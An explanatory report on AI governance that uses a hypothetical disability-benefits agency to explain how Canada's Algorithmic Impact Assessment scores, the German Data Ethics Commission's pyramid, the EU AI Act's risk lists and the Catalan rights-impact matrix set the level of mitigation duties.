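# Scaling AI Mitigation Measures to the Results of an Impact Assessment

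## What it means to scale mitigation to assessed impact

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. An impact assessment is a structured study, made before and during use, of the harm such a system could do to people and how the organisation will limit it. A mitigation measure is any step that makes a harm less likely, less severe or easier to put right. A graduated scheme is a set of rules under which the result of the assessment determines which mitigation measures the organisation must take. A system's impact level is the band it is placed in by the assessment. Baseline duties apply at every level, while graduated duties are added or become stricter as the level rises. Someone must also decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the measures are in place.

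In a hypothetical example of linking mitigation to assessed impact, a benefits agency handles 40,000 disability claims a year and uses two models. One reads incoming letters and sends each to a team. When it makes a mistake, a clerk usually forwards the letter and the agency loses a day. The other flags claims for extra checks before payment, and an officer makes the final decision. When it wrongly flags a claim, someone entitled to the money waits for it, perhaps for weeks, with rent due. If this happened with even 1% of claims, 400 people a year would face that delay, and if most of them had the same kind of disability, the agency would also have a discrimination problem.

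An assessment of the mail sorter can be short, and the duties that follow might be an accuracy check and a way for staff to report lost letters. An assessment of the flagging model has to cover who the claimants are, how long a wrong flag delays them and whether the agency can undo the damage. A high impact rating would then require outside review, reasons for each affected claimant, error rates for different groups and approval by a senior official. Even the mail sorter needs an assessment, because without one nobody would know that a medical report sent to the wrong team could miss a deadline and cause a sound claim to fail.

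Most AI impact assessments do not attach such consequences to their results. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, searched 181 documents and found 38 that gave practical guidance on carrying out an assessment. They concluded that these work best as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. That is a reasonable purpose, and vague answers can serve it. But when an assessment determines legal duties, a second person must be able to check the answers, because the organisation saves money if the result is low.

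### Why the duties differ

The case for scaling starts with the burden of scrutiny. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) divides that burden into intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a system or a pause in its use, and resources, meaning the staff time, computing and money spent on designing and running a test. Regulators also have limited resources. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers believed that too many rules were holding industry back and wanted to send scarce supervisory effort where it was most needed.

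Suppose the benefits agency had to apply one set of duties to every system it runs. If the rule-maker sets the duties high enough for the flagging model, the mail sorter also needs outside experts and senior approval. The agency either gives up a useful tool or, more likely, turns the reviews into a formality. Experts also have less time for the flagging model because they have to sign off mail sorters. If the duties are set low enough for the mail sorter, the flagging model gets little more than an accuracy check, even though claimants may lose their income. Duties set between these levels would still be excessive for the mail sorter and inadequate for the flagging model.

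The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same reasoning in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), concluding that tiers keep obligations in proportion to a system's risks and capabilities. One commenter to the NTIA called this "baseline plus", with some assurance for every system and extra obligations for riskier ones. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) applies tiers to audit schedules, with external audits every quarter for systems that raise safety or discrimination risks and twice a year for privacy or security risks. However, its tiers follow the rate of non-compliance in each category of recorded AI incident, which is a weak proxy for how badly the incidents hurt people.

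Critics reply that the value of this saving depends on the quality of the grading. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm, and that the choice of which risks to count tends to repeat existing views about whose interests matter. If a system is graded too low because the assessment overlooked someone, that person loses the safeguards a higher grade would have required. Some critics would also object to grading effects on rights at all, because they do not think rights are a matter of degree.

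### Where the idea came from

Graduated schemes combine two older practices, one of which, impact assessment, comes from environmental law. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst writes that the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made impact assessment a common tool, which others then copied for privacy, human rights, policing and surveillance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Reisman and colleagues proposed an algorithmic version in 2018, based on the environmental model, in which an organisation would describe a system and its purpose before using it.

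Selbst gives impact assessments two aims: to make the people who build a system think about its effects while it is still easy to change, and to leave a record of decisions that outsiders can use later. Neither aim requires heavier duties for a worse result. Selbst also sees a practical weakness in that the firms building the technology will carry out the assessments, since they have the necessary knowledge. He expects the first aim to succeed only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. Scaling duties to the result probably makes self-assessment a bigger problem, because the firm then gains directly from a low result.

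The rule that higher-stakes decisions require stronger safeguards comes from administrative law, the law on how public bodies make decisions. The Supreme Court of Canada stated it in a leading case, *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999). Mavis Baker, who had Canadian-born children, faced deportation and asked to stay on humanitarian grounds. An officer refused in a letter that gave no reasons. The court held that the greater a decision's importance and impact for those affected, "the more stringent the procedural protections that will be mandated".

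The decision's importance to the person affected was one of five factors in the judgment. The others were how closely the decision resembled a judicial one, what the statute provided (including whether it allowed an appeal), what procedure the person could legitimately expect, and what procedure the agency had chosen. The court found that fairness required written reasons but not an oral hearing, and it accepted a junior officer's notes as those reasons. Baker won because the notes suggested bias and because the officers had given too little weight to her children's interests. So even a decision that could uproot a family did not require every possible safeguard. A scheme based only on impact covers one of the court's factors and leaves the other four to ordinary law.

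Canada later wrote the principle into its rules for software. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) defines procedural fairness as increasing or decreasing with a decision's significance and its impact on rights and interests. It requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire, before using an automated decision system, and then to meet the requirements for the resulting level. In the directive's 2023 text, a system at the lowest of four levels needs no peer review and may decide without direct human involvement. At the highest level, at least two outside experts review the system or the department publishes its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, a human makes the final decision, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, approves the system's use.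 Other duties are the same at every level, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives as examples legal advice before development, monitoring of outcomes, and a way for people to challenge a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials launched the directive in March 2019 and new systems had to comply from April 2020. The government has amended it three times since, most recently in June 2025.

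In October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body the federal government had set up the year before, proposed a longer scale with a ban as its last step. The scale was meant to cover private companies as well as the state.

| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the general quality rules that apply to any product |
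| 2 | Some | Measures as needed, such as a published risk assessment, transparency duties, disclosure to supervisors and later checks |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possibly a licence before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, stricter oversight and transparency, possibly including a live connection through which supervisors can watch the system |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

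The commission's levels rise with "criticality", which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the damage to each person, the number of people affected and the effect on society as a whole, which may exceed the sum of the individual damage. Likelihood depends, among other things, on how large a part the algorithm plays in the decision and whether anyone can reverse the effects. The assessor must also consider the people involved with the software, so the assessment of the benefits model should include the officer who reads its flags. By these criteria, the mail sorter would be at Level 1 or 2. The flagging model would probably be at Level 3 at least, because the state runs it and claimants depend on the money.

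One duty depended only partly on a system's level in the pyramid. The commission wanted operators to label an algorithmic system, whatever its level, if people might confuse it with a human in a way that raises ethical problems, because even a system with a low overall level can present that particular danger.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2021), a think tank funded by a law firm and 80 companies, thought the pyramid was too complex for most organisations and likely to hold back innovation. It proposed that organisations first run a quick triage and do a full assessment only if the triage points to high risk. CIPL's members would benefit from lighter rules, but its point about triage is sound, since assessments take time that people could spend on other work.

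### Three ways to decide how much is enough

Designers of these schemes have settled on different answers to the question of who grades a system, and when.

In a scoring design, such as Canada's questionnaire, the department answers fixed questions about its own system, and the total score determines the system's level. The same answers always give the same level, and an outsider who has the answers can recalculate the score. But the score misses any harm that the questions leave out, and a single answer can move a project near a boundary to a different level.

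With a legal list, the legislator rather than the organisation decides in advance which uses are dangerous. The EU AI Act, for example, bans some uses and classes others as high-risk, including certain uses in essential public services. The benefits agency would look up its use of AI in the law. This is quick and harder to manipulate, but imprecise, because two systems in the same category can differ enormously in how many people they affect and how badly. In Canada the assessment determines the level, whereas in the EU the category comes first and an assessment may be one of the duties that follow from it. Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use.

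Case-by-case proportionality uses no fixed levels. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and Mougan and colleagues set out its three conditions. A measure must be suitable, meaning at least minimally effective in serving a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work equally well. It must also be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. They apply these conditions to evaluations of general-purpose AI models, using the example of a criminal who wants a model to find unknown security holes in software. A regulator might first require a cheap test in which the model gets strong hints about where the hole is. A model that fails even with these hints is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so testing can stop. If the model passes or the result is unclear, the regulator moves to more realistic and more expensive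 tests until it is confident enough in its risk estimate.

Mougan and colleagues write about AI models, but their reasoning is easy to apply to a benefits agency. Suppose a regulator is considering a quarterly external audit of the flagging model. The audit is suitable if it would reveal wrongful flags. It is not necessary if the agency could learn as much, at less cost, by having experienced officers recheck a random sample of claims each month. If the sample showed a problem, or if nobody trusted the agency to report it, there would again be a case for the audit. This approach fits the duty to the system better than a score or a list can, but it requires a lot of judgment from whoever decides. Mougan and colleagues concede that there is no settled method for weighing what a test reveals against what it costs, and two regulators could reach different answers on the same facts.

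In practice, proposals combine these designs. For instance, CIPL wanted the law to give examples of high-risk uses but let an organisation use its own assessment to show that its particular use was not high-risk.

### The techniques behind the duties

However a scheme sets the level, the duties it attaches draw heavily on five techniques that recur in frameworks for trustworthy AI.

- An independent audit, in which someone who neither built nor runs the system examines it against stated criteria, can find faults that the agency missed or preferred to ignore, but an auditor usually cannot force a repair and may overlook anything outside the criteria.
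- With an explanation, a claimant can spot a wrong fact and challenge the decision, though a clear account of an unfair rule leaves the rule as unfair as it was.
- Testing with metrics, such as the false-positive rate (the share of people who should not be flagged whom the system flags anyway), shows how often the model fails and for whom, but cannot settle how many wrongful delays are acceptable.
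- De-biasing, which means changing the data, the model or the decision threshold, can reduce unjustified differences between groups, yet it does nothing for a system that the agency should not be using at all.
- Consultation with claimants and disability organisations can bring out harms that the agency's data do not record, but it protects nobody if the agency has already fixed the design.

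## Scoring a system with Canada's questionnaire

Most questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment are multiple-choice, and the answers carry points. The Government of Canada added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts when it amended the directive in June 2025. As of May 2026, the government lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

If the benefits agency is a Canadian federal department, it has to score the flagging model even though an officer makes the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the rules to any system whose output influences an officer's decision about a client, and its examples include estimating the probability of fraud and giving a client a score. Whether the rules cover the mail sorter is less clear. The Secretariat, which maintains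 the questionnaire, excludes clerical tasks and the routing of messages by defined keywords, but includes the triage of applications by machine-generated criteria. The mail sorter is probably exempt as long as it only picks a team and makes no judgement about the claim.

### The questions and their points

The risk questions fall into six areas, and their points add up to the raw impact score. The sample questions in the table paraphrase the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), and the flagging model's scores in the last column are invented.

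| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Sample question | Flagging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Is the project in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a non-automated alternative for a long outage? | 6 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the algorithm be difficult to interpret or explain? | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Which categories does the decision belong to, such as social assistance or employment? | 1 |
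| Impact | 20 | 52 | Are the effects of the decision reversible? | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Will the system use data from several sources? | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | | 92 |

Some of the answers for the flagging model are facts. The decision concerns social assistance, which includes disability benefits, and the automation is partial because the model supports an officer. Other answers are estimates, such as whether the effects of a decision are likely to be brief, to last months, to last years or to be mostly perpetual. A three-week wait for money looks brief, but its effects last longer if the claimant loses their flat over unpaid rent. The agency also has to rate, on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", what the decision could do to people's rights, their equality and dignity, their health and their economic interests. Probably the most important question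 for a model that flags claims uses the same scale and is about people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

The mitigation questions have their own total of 77 points. Four of them, worth 10 points, are about consultation. The other 37, worth 67 points, cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. For example, the agency states whether it has a documented process for testing data for bias, whether it records which version of the model supported each decision, and whether it logs cases where an officer overrode the system.

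Officials set the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), which draws on interviews with two members of the Treasury Board team behind the questionnaire, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall. In one scored project, Machine Learning Workload, a model sorts employment insurance claims that may need recalculating. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the project shows 4 points each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems. Answers of "little to no impact" on health and on economic interests added 1 point each.

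That project used an earlier version of the questionnaire, which had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. The system area carried no points in that version and the algorithm area only 6, so their combined share of the total has since grown from about 5% to 19%. The impact area's share has fallen from 33% to 31%. Because the maximum has changed, raw scores from different versions are not directly comparable. A score of 30 was 23.8% of the old maximum and would be 17.8% of the new one.

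### Who should answer, and when

The Government of Canada wants departments to complete the form twice. The first time is at the beginning of the design phase, when the result can still shape the project. The second is before the system goes into use, to check that the answers describe what the department built. The department publishes only the second set of answers. Many of the questions change tense between the two versions. For example, a department first says whether it will test the system on clients with different disabilities, and later whether it has done so. After launch, the department has to review the form on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

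No single person is likely to know all the answers. The government recommends a team with several kinds of expertise and expects the department to consult its lawyers from the concept stage, as well as its privacy office and its specialists in diversity and inclusion. According to Kaye, IT departments often ran the early assessments, and Deshaies thought technical experts with no background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped for the task. For the flagging model, the team would need the data scientists who built it, an officer who reads the flags, and someone who has dealt with claimants whose payments were late. The data scientists can say how often the model is wrong, but they probably don't know how a wrong flag affects a household.

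Answering the around 80 questions in the older tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, takes at least 35 minutes, according to its start page. Most of the work is in gathering information beforehand, such as who the clients are, what barriers they face and how long the effects of a decision last.

### From points to a level

The tool converts the score to a percentage of the 169 available points to find the level. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and 76% or more is Level IV (very high). The flagging model scored 92 points, or 54.4%, which puts it at Level III.

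If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise the mitigation score has no effect. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 points.

Suppose the agency has 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%. The score stays at 92, and the model remains at Level III. The agency then notices that officers have no way to report problems with the model, so it sets up a feedback form and gains one point. (The value is invented, though many mitigation answers on older forms were worth 1 or 2.) It now has 62 points, or 80.5%. The deduction is 15% of 92, or 13.8 points, which leaves a score of 78.2. That is 46.3% of 169, so the model drops to Level II, which has lighter duties.

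The deduction lowers the level only for systems that start near the bottom of a band. With a raw score of 105, the flagging model would have 89.25 points (52.8%) after the deduction and stay at Level III. The same calculation gives the ranges for each boundary.

| Change of level | Raw scores for which the deduction is enough | Approximate share of the higher band |
|---|---|---|
| IV to III | 129 to 149 | half |
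| III to II | 87 to 99 | a third |
| II to I | 44 to 49 | a seventh |

The ranges are approximate at the edges because the published bands are in whole percentages. A raw score of 100 comes to 50.3% after the deduction, which falls between the end of Level II and the start of Level III, so its level depends on how the tool rounds. Because the deduction is a percentage of the raw score, it removes the most points from the systems with the highest raw scores. As the last column shows, it can move about half of the possible scores in the top band to a lower one.

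In many cases the deduction doesn't change the level. Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports the scores of a real system that approves the eligibility of routine applications from foreign students and passes the rest to officers. Assessed on the current version of the questionnaire, it had 58 risk points and 69 mitigation points. The mitigation score is 89.6% of the maximum, so the deduction applies and lowers the risk score from 58 to 49.3. Both risk scores are in Level II, at 34.3% and 29.2% of the maximum.

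### Why carrying out the duties does not lower the level

The Government of Canada states that implementing the measures required for a level "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which one more mitigation point moved the flagging model from Level III to Level II.

The agency reports its mitigation while it fills in the questionnaire, and the tool uses those answers to work out the level. The level then sets the agency's duties, such as review by an outside expert. Completing the review does not lower the level. If it did, the agency could move to a level with lighter duties and then argue that it no longer had to meet the other duties of the original level.

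However, measures the agency takes after the first assessment can lower its level when it fills in the form again. Only a new assessment with updated information can change a project's level, and every project gets a second assessment before launch. Suppose the agency had 55 mitigation points at the design stage and was at Level III. Over the following year, it writes down its procedure for testing data, trains its officers not to trust the flags too readily, and starts a log of overrides. If these are worth seven points, its score rises to 62 on the second form, and the published result is Level II. At least some of the credit is for things the agency had to do anyway. For example, giving clients a way to challenge a decision is a baseline duty under the directive, and it is also among the mitigation questions (the older form gave 2 points for it).

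The first assessment is also generous in counting planned mitigation measures. A department that intends to test its data for bias can truthfully answer "yes" and receive the points. It should lose those points in the second assessment if it never did the testing.

Safeguards also affect the raw score because some of the risk questions are about precautions. One is whether the department has tested the system's performance for clients of different ages, races and languages. On the older form for the employment insurance project, answering "yes" to a question about checking that the use of personal information was properly limited added no points, and "no" would presumably have added some. A precaution can therefore keep the raw score down even if the department doesn't reach the 80% threshold.

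### What a total can hide

Adding up points treats all risks as interchangeable. A system with every point in the data, system and algorithm areas would have 87 points, or 51.5%, and would be at Level III with no points for its effects on people. A system with every point in the project, decision and impact areas would have 82 points, or 48.5%, and would be at Level II, even though its department had chosen the most serious answer to every question about harm.

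No real system looks like either of these. A system that makes grave decisions about people nearly always uses personal data about them, and on the older form that alone added 6 points, which would lift the second system to Level III. But Level IV starts at about 129 points, so to reach it the second system would need 47 of the 87 points for data, system and algorithm. A simple, easily explained set of rules that runs on the agency's own records might never score that many, however much it harmed claimants.

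Adding up points has some merit because risks accumulate. When a system draws on several databases and feeds its results into other systems, an error is harder to trace and can spread further. But addition alone cannot let certain answers determine the impact level by themselves. To allow that, a designer could keep the points and add a minimum, so that a system with irreversible effects, for example, could not be rated below Level III regardless of the department's other answers.

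The total does not account for the number of people a system affects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments what proportion of their clients the system will apply to, but not how many people that is. The flagging model covers all 40,000 claims a year, and the answer would be the same if there were only 400. This omission is strange, since Germany's Data Ethics Commission counted the number of people affected towards severity.

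### Unknown answers

If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Government of Canada tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for the mitigation questions, because the lowest score means no credit. For example, a department that does not know whether its model keeps a proper record of its outputs should not get points for record-keeping.

For the risk questions, the effect is the opposite. Two agencies with identical flagging models could get different scores. One interviews claimants, learns that delayed payments lead some of them to skip medication, and rates the effect on health as high. The other has never looked into it and, following the instruction, selects "little to no impact". The agency that did the research gets the higher score and possibly heavier duties. This discourages agencies from investigating harms, and the problem is worst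 for new systems, about which people know least.

The instruction is useful at the start of a project, when much is still undecided but the form requires an answer. The second assessment should replace guesses with facts. But the instruction applies to that assessment too, and I can find nothing in the instruction's wording that requires a department to establish those facts.

The 2025 text reduces the problem by adding an "unsure" option to a few questions, such as whether the training data represent the clients and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. A department that picks it has to explain why, which at least puts the gap on the public record. A more cautious scheme would assign an unknown risk the highest score until the department had an answer, which would give the agency a reason to interview its claimants.

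### One point either side of a line

Two assessments by Employment and Social Development Canada show that small differences can change a project's impact level. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an earlier project describes a one-off use of machine learning to sort old employment insurance recalculations, so that staff could close those unlikely to change anyone's benefit. That project scored 27 points and was rated Level II. The Machine Learning Workload project had the same purpose, and the same analyst completed a newer version of the questionnaire for it. It scored 30 points but was rated Level I.

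Part of the explanation is that the questionnaire had changed, but so had the answers. For the earlier project, the analyst answered "yes" to the question about intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points, but the answer for the later project was "no". If "yes" was still worth 3 points, it would have raised the later project's score to 33 out of 126, or 26.2%, which is Level II. The department would then have needed a peer review and a public notice, neither of which it needed at Level I. The projects were not identical, so the analyst may have had a good reason for the new answer, but the form has no space at that question to explain it.

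The 80% threshold for mitigation creates a sharper jump. For the flagging model, the 62nd mitigation point takes 13.8 points off the score, while the 61 before it and the 15 after it take off nothing. An agency with 40 points gains nothing on its score from one more safeguard. An agency with 61 has a strong incentive to add one, and it may well choose the cheapest rather than the one that would help claimants most. A sliding deduction, in which each mitigation point took a little off the score, would remove this jump, although the boundaries between the levels would remain.

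### Scoring one's own project

These weaknesses matter more because the department that wants the system also answers the questions, and it can see how each answer affects the score. The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code, in which each answer's label ends with its weight, and the older start page displays a running score. Departments can use the tool as often as they like, and their answers stay on their own computers, so nobody outside sees the earlier attempts.

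This openness is useful because a team that sees its score jump when it connects a third database may decide it doesn't need the database. Selbst hoped impact assessments would produce early changes of this kind. But a team that would prefer to be at Level II can also use the running score to work out which answer to revise.

A department can honestly arrive at a low score because many of the answers are matters of opinion. According to Immigration News Canada, the immigration department counted the effects of its study permit decisions as reversible because refused applicants have 90 days to reapply or can go to court. A student who has to leave in the middle of a degree might consider the effects irreversible. The written explanations are supposed to justify such choices, but they don't affect the score, even when they are weak. In the Machine Learning Workload form, the explanation for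 "little to no impact" on rights is a paragraph about reducing the backlog, and the same paragraph is repeated for equality, dignity and privacy.

The government has several safeguards against this. The second assessment catches plans that were never carried out, though the same department completes it. Departments also have to provide supporting documents for their answers on request. A senior official has to take responsibility for the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official, should approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it. Approving the assessment gives that official a personal reason to read it, but the official's own programme usually needs the system.

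Publication lets people whose interests differ from the department's examine its answers. Kaye reports that Canadian immigration lawyers use the published assessments as their main public source on the systems that handle their clients' applications. Outsiders can object to an answer that looks wrong, but they can less easily challenge one that depends on facts inside the department, such as how long a flagged claim really waits. Deshaies believes that assessments are more robust when the Treasury Board team helps with them, but departments do not have to work with the team.

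Peer review is the strongest check on the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by comparing the answers with the available evidence and confirming the level. If discrepancies call for a new assessment, reviewers should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. For example, a reviewer of the flagging model could ask for the records of past delays and question an answer of "brief".

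But only projects at Level II or above need a peer review. If the agency understates the flagging model's risks and scores it at Level II instead of Level III, a reviewer might still notice. If the agency understates them enough to reach Level I, the directive doesn't require anyone outside the department to check the score before launch, even though that score most needs checking. A rule-maker could close much of this gap at modest cost by requiring an independent recheck of a random sample of Level I results each year.

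## Other ways to set the level

A department that fills in Canada's questionnaire has a good deal of control over its own level. Organizations have much less control under the EU AI Act because the law itself lists the dangerous uses.

### Looking the system up in a list

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unjustifiably badly because of their score. A system is high-risk if a regulated product, such as a medical device, depends on it for safety, or if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, policing and essential services. Article 50 adds transparency duties for certain systems, whatever their risk class, such as making sure that a chatbot's users know they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties for most other systems, but it has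 separate rules for general-purpose models.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to its recitals, this was because the technical standards that providers need and the national arrangements for supervision were late. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, lists the new dates. The law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency duties kept their original date, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the date for two new bans.

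| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

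If the benefits agency were in the EU, its flagging model would fall under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The model only picks claims for a check, but that probably still counts as evaluating eligibility, because the check decides whether the claimant gets paid. Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud only in its entry on credit scoring.

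The agency could also try Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption is for systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate such things as their health, finances or reliability. A model that predicts from claimants' records whose claim is doubtful profiles people, so it can't be exempt, even though flagging a claim for an officer looks like preparatory work. The mail sorter is probably not in Annex III. If it were, it would have a good case for exemption, since the Act's recitals mention sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural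 task.

So a lawyer could classify both systems in an afternoon, without answering 106 questions. But the classification is crude. *Taking AI risks seriously* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2023) argues that the Act's categories are static and depend on broad fields of application, so the law may misjudge how large a risk is. It proposes applying the categories to specific scenarios instead, based on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how well someone can respond. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Martin Ebers, 2024) objects that the Act fixes its high-risk categories in advance, with little empirical evidence and without weighing a system's benefits against its risks.

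In the benefits example, a town that handles 50 claims a year is in the same class as a national agency that handles 40,000. The list also has gaps, and the 2026 amendment contains evidence of one. Its recitals explain why organisations may need sensitive personal data to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class, and give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. They say that bias in such a tool can restrict people's rights or keep whole groups from public services, which raises the question of why such tools are not classed as high-risk.

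Lists change slowly. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III of the AI Act without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. A new ban requires the full legislative process. Apps that undress people in photographs spread after the Act entered into force in August 2024, and the ban on them did not begin to apply until December 2026.

In return, organisations get an answer they can rely on before they spend money. A company can find out whether a planned product is high-risk, and its competitors will get the same answer. A provider has no running score to watch while revising its answers, but it can still influence how the system is described. The amendment narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and it leaves the provider to determine that purpose. Systems that only optimise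 performance or add convenience no longer count, so a provider has a reason to describe its product in those terms. Article 6(3) also leaves the first judgement to the provider, who has to document it. The authorities have to investigate a system before they can overrule that judgement or fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

### Rating each right in a matrix

The agency cannot learn from a list how badly its own model might hurt its claimants. Several European organisations assess this with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood rating with a severity rating. The best documented one is in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), which the Catalan data protection authority and a working group published. The assessor lists the rights that the system could affect and rates each right separately on four indicators,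 as low, medium, high or very high.

Take the claimants' right to social security. The ratings below are invented, but they follow the definitions in the model.

| Indicator | What it measures | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Medium | The harm "may occur", as the model wrongly flags 1% of claims |
| Exposure | How many of the people concerned it could reach | Very high | Every claim goes through the model |
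| Gravity | How much it interferes with the right | High | Weeks without income are a serious interference |
| Effort | How hard it is to overcome and reverse | High | The model's own examples of "high" include economic loss and worsening health |

The assessor then combines the ratings in three steps. Probability and exposure give the likelihood, which is high. Gravity and effort give the severity, which is also high. Likelihood and severity together give the overall impact on this right, which is also high.

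The steps are mechanical, but the inputs require judgment. If the assessor had called the delay "significant" instead of "serious", gravity would be medium, which would lower both severity and the overall impact to medium. The definitions hardly help the assessor choose, because those for medium and high gravity differ only in those two adjectives.

Exposure is just as ambiguous. It could refer to the 40,000 claims that go through the model or to the 400 people it wrongly delays. If it refers to the 400 people, exposure is low. Likelihood is then medium, even if the assessor raises probability to high because some delays are almost certain. Case studies by Mantelero and colleagues use both readings. For a university platform that predicts which students will drop out, exposure is very high for privacy, because the platform monitors everyone, but low for dignity, because only a few students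 have circumstances that the data miss.

A scheme that attaches legal duties to such ratings would need more precise definitions. For instance, the rule-maker could define any loss of income lasting more than two weeks as serious.

The main advantage of the Catalan model over Canada's questionnaire is that it rates each right separately, so a low impact on data protection does not offset a high impact on freedom of expression. The model gives the system no overall level. This reflects the law, since a court does not excuse a violation of one right because the others are fine. One right can still outweigh another where they conflict, but the assessor considers that only after rating each of them. A graduated scheme needs a single level, however, and the simplest way to get one without averaging is to use the highest rating that any right receives.

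The matrix also lets assessors rate the same software differently depending on context, which a list cannot do. One of the case studies concerns a tool that predicts from medical images how cancer patients will respond to treatment. Its developers train it on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries and plan to test it on other continents. The assessors rated its impact on the right to health as high for European patients whose follow-up care could correct an error, and as very high for patients outside Europe or patients whose disease would not allow a correction.

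In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox defined risk as the frequency of a harm multiplied by its severity. He found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many different risks fall in the same cell, and some smaller risks get higher ratings than larger ones.

The Catalan grid can produce such a reversal if its labels are given numbers. Suppose a likelihood of 50% to 75% is high, a likelihood above 75% is very high, and a loss of €2,000 to €3,000 is of high severity. A 76% chance of losing €2,100 then has very high likelihood and high severity, so its overall impact is very high. A 74% chance of losing €2,900 has high likelihood and high severity, so its overall impact is only high. But the second case has the larger expected loss, at about €2,150 compared with about €1,600.

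Cox also showed that risk matrices can do worse than chance when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe. Benefits administration roughly fits this pattern, with many short delays and a few evictions.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, criticises Canada's questionnaire and prefers descriptive labels to numbers. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan authority, he said that descriptions are typical in the field of fundamental rights. Interference with dignity cannot be measured in units, so a score of 3 would only look like a measurement, and people might be tempted to add it to other scores. He also said that the scale has four steps because with three or five, everyone would pick the middle one.

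This answers only part of Cox's objection. Without numbers, nobody can prove that the grid put two harms in the wrong order, but the order may still be wrong. A wrong order matters because the Catalan model is also meant to help organisations compare the impact on different rights and decide which to deal with first, and Cox thought matrices did that kind of ranking badly. He also complained that two people can give the same risk different ratings, and labels don't prevent that. The grid is less open to these objections when an assessor uses it to think through one right at a time and write down the reasons.

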